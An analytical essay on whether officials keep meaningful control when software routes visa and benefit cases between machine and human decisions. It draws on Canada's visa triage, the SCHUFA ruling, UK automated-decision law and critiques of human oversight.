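An agency that automates visa or benefits decisions faces the same question as a commander who sets a threshold for strikes, namely whether setting the threshold counts as exercising judgment over each case. The people affected by the agency's decisions have legal rights.

### The case that the router decides

The router determines which cases people see. When it doesn't defer a case, the model's answer takes effect, and in ordinary operation nobody reviews the choice not to defer. Officials can therefore disagree only in the cases they receive, because they never hear about the others.

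Suppose an agency receives 10,000 applications for a benefit. A machine decides those that score above a threshold, and officials decide the rest. At a threshold of 0.95, officials decide 4,000 applications. If a manager lowers the threshold to 0.90, they decide only 2,500. The 1,500 people whose applications score between 0.90 and 0.95 lose a human decision, even though no official declined to read their files. These applicants have no way of knowing that a person would have decided their case a week earlier.

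The objection is about who holds the authority, so it applies even if giving that authority to a router leads to good decisions. The change may not make the decisions any worse. If the scores are calibrated, the model gets between 75 and 150 of the 1,500 cases wrong, while officials who get a tenth of such cases wrong would have made 150 errors.

In practice, people often see a smaller share of cases than this. Leitão and colleagues give the example of online fraud, where analysts might examine 5% of purchases, and Nalisnick and colleagues say that humans usually handle a small share of cases under learning to defer.

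Canada's immigration department runs a router of this kind for visitor visas. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the department's published impact assessment, an outside peer review and applicants' Reddit posts. The system sorts applications into tiers by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible, but it can't refuse anyone. Officers make the final decision on every application and can reopen an automatic finding of eligibility if they come across a reason to.

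The router still determines whose eligibility an officer examines from the start, even though people formally make every decision. Imagine two applicants with equally good cases. The system finds the first eligible, while the second goes to an officer who refuses one in ten applications of that quality. The second applicant is worse off because an officer judged their eligibility. Routing can be a form of power whether it sends an applicant to the system or to a person, and a human decision isn't always the better one to receive. Das and colleagues found little detail in the assessment about how the tiers work or how routing affects outcomes, so outsiders can't tell how large such differences are.

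### The reply from general rules

Officials have long governed through general rules. Legislators who set an income limit for a benefit decide thousands of claims without reading any of them, and those decisions are still attributed to the legislators. A deferral threshold could be another such rule. People set it, decide how much weight to give each type of error, choose which cases the system may handle, and can change any of these choices or switch the system off.

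This is a good defence of a fixed rule like the one for ETIAS, the EU's travel permit, but a weaker defence of a confidence threshold. Legislators who lower an income limit from £20,000 to £19,000 know who will lose the benefit, because the limit is based on the fact that matters. A manager who lowers the threshold to 0.90 chooses how many people lose a human decision, but knows only that the model's confidence is slightly lower for these 1,500 people. They might be mostly self-employed, or mostly from one town. The manager could find out by running last year's applications through both settings and reading a sample of the files affected by the change.

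People can also check an income limit against their own payslips, but they can't look up the confidence score a model gave their case. Das and colleagues found visa applicants on Reddit comparing cases to work out what the department wanted. One poster said a friend was refused a transit visa for insufficient funds, although he had reported C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours. Officers make all refusals in this system, so human decisions can be just as hard to understand.

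### Two conditions for control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer a way to test both positions. They start from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which a person controls an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. They derive two conditions by extending this theory to processes that include machines.

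The first is tracking, which requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. Besides giving right answers, the system must be disposed to act differently if the relevant facts were different. One of their examples is a classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It did well on its photographs, but it would label a husky in the snow a wolf.

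The second is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects. This person doesn't have to act when those effects occur. Drunk drivers may be unable to control the car when they crash, but they are responsible because they chose to drink earlier.

Neither condition requires a person to look at each case. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that control doesn't always need a human decision close in time to the action, and they allow the relevant reasons to be a legislator's or designer's instead of the operator's. People may therefore still have had control over the 1,500 applications that nobody read. This supports the defenders of general rules, but only for routers that meet both conditions.

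If the agency believes an official should read any application where a mistaken refusal would leave a family homeless, engineers can test whether the router tracks that reason. They can take an application that scored 0.93, change only the facts that put the family at risk, and run it again. If the score stays at 0.93, the machine still decides the case, so the router doesn't track the reason. Engineers could run this test on a few hundred old files before launch. Penalizing this kind of error more heavily would change the route, provided the system receives the information. The test can't determine which reasons are relevant, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who disagree about values may also disagree about whether a system is under control.

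Tracing can fail even when many competent people are involved. Suppose an engineer knows that the scores are unreliable for self-employed applicants but assumes that the agency checks those cases. The manager accepts responsibility for every decision but believes the scores are equally reliable for everyone. The condition requires one person to have both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, and neither of them does, so there is a gap.

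On this account, operators also have a duty to check in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers must make that check possible. Canadian officers can't easily make this check, because the department doesn't tell them the triage rules or the system's analysis of a file. The department wants to keep the system from influencing their judgment, and the experiments in which wrong AI answers misled people suggest that this is sensible. It could serve both purposes by telling officers how triage works in general and where it tends to fail, while still withholding the system's analysis of each application.

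Meeting the conditions for meaningful human control doesn't make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of it, and so is an agency that deliberately tunes its software to refuse as many claims as possible. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes the concept's purpose as avoiding situations in which no moral agent is responsible. Avoiding them is worthwhile, but claimants also need the responsible person to treat them fairly.

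### Thresholds that nobody set

A router trained by learning to defer may have no threshold for a manager to set. For each case, it compares the estimated chances that the official and the machine are right, so the main choices left to people are the consultation cost, c, and how much weight to give different errors.

Choosing these numbers involves moral judgments. If an error counts as a loss of 1, setting c at 0.02 means that the agency would conduct up to 50 reviews to prevent one error. At 0.05, it would conduct at most 20. An engineer might pick 0.05 because it produced a good balance in testing, without thinking of it as a policy on wrongful refusals.

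The tracking condition doesn't specify which humans' reasons the system has to follow, so a router that faithfully applies an engineer's costs could meet it unless somebody argues that other people's reasons are the relevant ones. That argument is easy to make for a public benefit, because legislators created the benefit and officials answer for it. Engineers could ask those officials a question they can understand, such as how many hours of staff time they would spend to prevent one wrongful refusal. If a review takes half an hour, an answer of 25 hours gives a c of 0.02, and an answer of 10 hours gives 0.05.

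Retraining adds another difficulty, because a person who understands the router may not understand the retrained version. The peer reviewers of Canada's system endorsed retraining every three months. They also recommended experimenting with more complex models, but the department kept its decision trees, which sort applications through a series of explicit tests, because they are easier to explain. An official can compare two trees and see what has changed. With a neural network, the agency would have to run the same old files through both versions and read the ones that were routed differently.

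When the threshold moves with the workload, two identical applications can take different routes because one arrived on a busy day. The staff shortage is a real reason for the difference, but it has nothing to do with the applicant. This isn't necessarily wrong, since nurses in a crowded emergency room also ration their attention. Tracing could place responsibility on whoever set the staffing level, but only if that person knew that it also determined the threshold. The agency could set a limit below which the threshold cannot fall, and let files wait once it is reached. Understaffing would then cause visible delays rather than an unnoticed loss of human decisions.

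### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

EU law has addressed a similar problem with credit scores. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sends it to lenders. A woman identified as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked the agency for her data. It told her the score and outlined its method, but called the details a trade secret and said its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint, and the court that heard her appeal referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

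Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself such a decision when the score plays "a determining role" in granting credit. The court reasoned that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a probability, that the credit agency SCHUFA's calculation was automated, and that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

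A case note, also titled *OQ v Land Hessen*, points out that a human employee of the bank had made the final decision. The judges worried that the rules could be circumvented if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The agency could then withhold its explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank couldn't give one because it didn't have the information. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the CJEU accepted the German court's description of how heavily lenders rely on the scores and did not establish this itself, so the result could differ for a lender that often overrules the score.

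The CJEU's reasoning in SCHUFA, which did not involve a router, applies differently to different cases under triage. If the machine decides an application alone and the effects are significant, Article 22 applies even without the SCHUFA ruling. The agency couldn't defend itself by pointing out that officials decide a quarter of all applications, because the article concerns the decision about a particular person.

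SCHUFA matters most for deferred cases in which the official sees the model's answer. If officials almost always follow that answer, it may legally be the decision, even though a person signed the letter. The court didn't specify how often is too often. A high rate of agreement is also ambiguous, since officials might agree with 95% of answers because 95% are right. The share of wrong answers that officials accepted would be more informative. If they accepted nine in ten of the answers that later proved wrong, they were probably adding little judgment of their own.

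It is less clear whether choosing the route is itself a decision. If an official decides a deferred case without seeing a score, the router has determined who decides but not the result, and SCHUFA probably doesn't apply. The argument for applying it is stronger when the route itself has serious effects, such as a long delay or a much higher chance of refusal. An operator could object that a confidence score evaluates the model's answer and not the person. But the software calculates that score from the person's data, and the judges' concern about circumvention suggests they would look at the score's effect.

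If Article 22 applies, it prohibits the decision in principle, even if the person affected doesn't invoke it. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. A benefits agency would normally need a law that allowed it to keep its router.

### The British test of human involvement

The UK inherited Article 22 but has since replaced it. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict things about a person.

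Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An organisation may now automate most significant decisions, as long as it informs people, lets them make representations and contest the outcome, and gives them human intervention if they ask. The older approach largely survives for sensitive data, such as health records, where automation requires explicit consent, or a legal or contractual basis together with a substantial public interest. Software that cleared mammograms without a radiologist would probably have to meet that stricter standard. Public Law Project's *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill* objected that, for all other data, the change removes people's existing right not to have a computer make significant decisions about them.

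The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on the test in March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, a person who is meaningfully involved should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
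- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take account of the data and factors behind the decision.

The person should do this for every decision, before it takes effect. Spot checks aren't enough, because they leave some people's cases unchecked. Designing the system doesn't count either, because it happens long before anyone applies. The ICO therefore rejects the defence from general rules, at least as a way of showing that a human took part in a particular decision. Setting a threshold looks more like design than review, so the 1,500 applications would count as solely automated.

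The ICO regards a system that evaluates personal information as making decisions. It doesn't treat a simple rule that a person has set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, as a decision by the system. A defender of thresholds might invoke this exception because a person also sets a threshold of 0.90, but that threshold applies to the result of an evaluation of personal information.

Another of the ICO's examples, in *What is ADM?* (2026), comes close to treating routing itself as a decision. A hospital's software predicts each patient's risk and sorts patients by urgency. The ICO classes this as automated decision-making if no one is meaningfully involved, even though hospital staff presumably treat the patients afterwards. The software determines how soon patients get attention, not whether a person or a machine decides their case. But a router that made some people wait months for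 an official would be hard to distinguish from the hospital's software.

Organisations often misjudge whether their software supports decisions or makes them. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that many employers described their recruitment software as decision support, although the regulator's evidence suggested that there was often no meaningful human involvement. Employers can easily make this mistake with a CV filter, because managers carefully consider every candidate they see but never meet the ones the filter removed. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a meeting with the regulator where participants said a key challenge was proving that human involvement is more than a token.

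Under the British test, the 1,500 applicants would no longer get a human decision by default and would have to request one. If 5% asked, 75 would get one. The record of appeals shows that the people with the strongest grievances aren't necessarily the ones who ask.

The standard could also change. The act lets ministers, with Parliament's approval, make regulations on when human involvement counts as meaningful, so a future government could accept a threshold combined with spot checks. The test is already looser for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if a human has no opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. Having that opportunity might therefore be enough to pass the test, even if nobody uses it. The ICO's guidance was still a draft in March, and Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* reported that the final version was due later in 2026, with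 a statutory code of practice to follow.

### Whether human oversight works

All these rules assume that involving a person improves the decision. Green (2021) disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a survey of 41 policies. According to Green, the evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies ask, because they tend to accept bad recommendations and reject good ones. Green adds that the policies make matters worse by giving governments a reason to adopt faulty algorithms, since a human is supposedly there to catch the errors. When something goes wrong, vendors and agencies can shift the blame to the employee who approved the decision.

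The first flaw affects triage less than advice, because an official who receives a deferred case without the model's answer decides the case rather than checking the model's decision. Triage can also give that official more time for each case. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), a notice of Green's comments to the Financial Times, quotes the complaint that overseers "have many cases to review". If the agency has 200 hours of staff time, officials can spend three minutes on each of 4,000 applications, or nearly five on each of 2,500. The manager who lowered the threshold may therefore have improved the remaining human decisions, unless the agency used the change to cut staff.

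The second flaw affects triage more. An agency can truthfully announce that officials decide the hard cases, and this may reassure the public about the 7,500 that no official reads. The official who handles deferred cases is also an obvious person to blame for mistakes in the other cases, although they had no part in deciding them.

A philosophical reply to Green is that people should still bring their own reasons to a decision, even when the machine is more accurate. Lange (2025) defends this position against preemptionism in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. On the preemptionist view, if a system reliably outperforms you, you should replace your own reasons with its answer, because mixing the two will on average make you less accurate. The reasoning for letting a machine decide its high-confidence cases alone is similar. Lange objects that such systems are opaque and rarely signal uncertainty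 when they fail, so people may wrongly assume that the system's answer already accounts for everything they know.

On Lange's own view, a person should treat the system's answer as one strong reason among others. By default they should defer to it, but they should hold back in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area where people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors.
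- A comparably reliable expert or system disagrees.
- The person has evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Software could test for the first three, for example by checking for unfamiliar cases, using audit results and running a second model. The fourth requires someone who knows the case, and when a machine makes the decision, that may be only the applicant. An agency could ask on the form whether anything about the application is unusual, and send every yes to an official. Too many people might say yes, but those with something to explain would get a human decision before a refusal instead of after it.

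Lange admits that weighing evidence this way is demanding in practice. Even professionals can get it wrong, as the radiologists did when they treated the AI's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own. Lange's view is more convincing as an account of good oversight than as evidence that officials can provide it.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification through a democratic process before the agency could start. For a router, the evidence should include error rates on both sides of the threshold and tests of how well officials decide the cases they receive. This would move the main human decision to a point where people have time to think, but it would not give applicants a person to talk to.

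### Comparing designs

A human-set threshold, a category of decisions reserved for people and a published deferral rate each give people a different kind of control.

| Design | What it gives people | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human-set threshold | Control over how many cases officials decide | Nobody chooses which cases those are |
| Reserved category | A human decision in every case of one kind | It costs staff time and leaves other errors alone |
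| Published deferral rate | Information that outsiders can use to object | It gives no one the power to change the setting |

Refusal is the decision most often reserved for humans. Canada's visa system and ETIAS both reserve it. *AllotNet* (2026), which describes a model for allocating humanitarian aid, applies the same rule generally, saying that the system may build a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". The paper tested its model on an artificial population, so it can't show how the rule would work with real applicants. It accepts Green's point that human oversight guarantees nothing, but leaves the final judgment to a person whom others can ask for reasons.

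Reserving refusals for officials can protect more people with less work than raising the threshold. At a threshold of 0.90, the machine decides 7,500 of the 10,000 applications and officials decide the other 2,500. Suppose the machine would refuse a tenth of its applications at every level of confidence. Sending those 750 refusals to officials would add 750 reviews, for a total of 3,250 human decisions. Returning the threshold to 0.95 would add 1,500 reviews, for a total of 4,000, but officials would see only 150 of the 750 refusals.

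If officials know that the machine can approve applications but not refuse them, they may guess that a straightforward file reached them because the machine would have refused it, and may treat that as a recommendation. Mixing in some applications that the machine would have approved would make that guess less reliable. A queue can also reject people without anyone refusing them. If an aid agency has money for 500 families and its software ranks 2,000, those near the bottom will get nothing.

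The rule works only where the harmful outcome is fairly rare. In breast screening, a mistaken "normal" can harm a patient most, but most results are normal. A programme that reserved all normal results for radiologists would lose nearly all the labour savings from triage. It could instead reserve a smaller group, such as women with a high inherited risk.

Fixed categories can also come from legislation. *AllotNet* explains that the EU's AI Act treats software as high-risk, and requires effective human oversight of it, when public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Those duties don't apply until December 2027. A charity that makes the same decisions about its own cases is covered only if it acts on behalf of a public authority. The requirement for human oversight therefore depends on who runs the system, even though a hungry family's need is the same in either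 case.

Publishing deferral rates is easy and would have exposed the manager's change, since the share of cases decided by officials fell from 40% to 25%. But an overall rate can hide a larger drop for one group. Suppose 1,000 of the applicants are self-employed, and officials used to decide 400 of their cases but now decide 100. Their rate has fallen from 40% to 10%, while everyone else's has fallen only to about 27%. An agency should therefore publish rates for each group, along with the number of people each change of setting affects.

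Canada's experience suggests that governments should publish a triage system's results as well as its safeguards. The immigration department's impact assessment lists bias tests, audit trails and logs of overrides, but many of these documents aren't public, and only nine of the assessment's 65 questions about risk asked for a long answer. It rates the system's effect on people's rights and freedoms as little or none. On Reddit, one applicant described a time-sensitive job offer, another said their parents had been refused visas for a summer visit, and others discussed official waiting times that had risen from around 210 days to more than 390. These posts don't show that triage caused the delays, and the assessment doesn't include the figures applicants would need to find out whether it did.

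Published figures would be most useful if someone had to approve them, as in Green's proposal. A legislature or regulator could approve a range, since requiring a public review for every small adjustment would be unworkable for a router that retrains every three months. For example, the range could require officials to decide between 20% and 30% of applications overall, at least 15% in every group, and all refusals. The agency could adjust its router within those limits but would need new approval to go beyond them, much as Directive 3000.09 requires a new review when a weapon changes beyond what officials approved.
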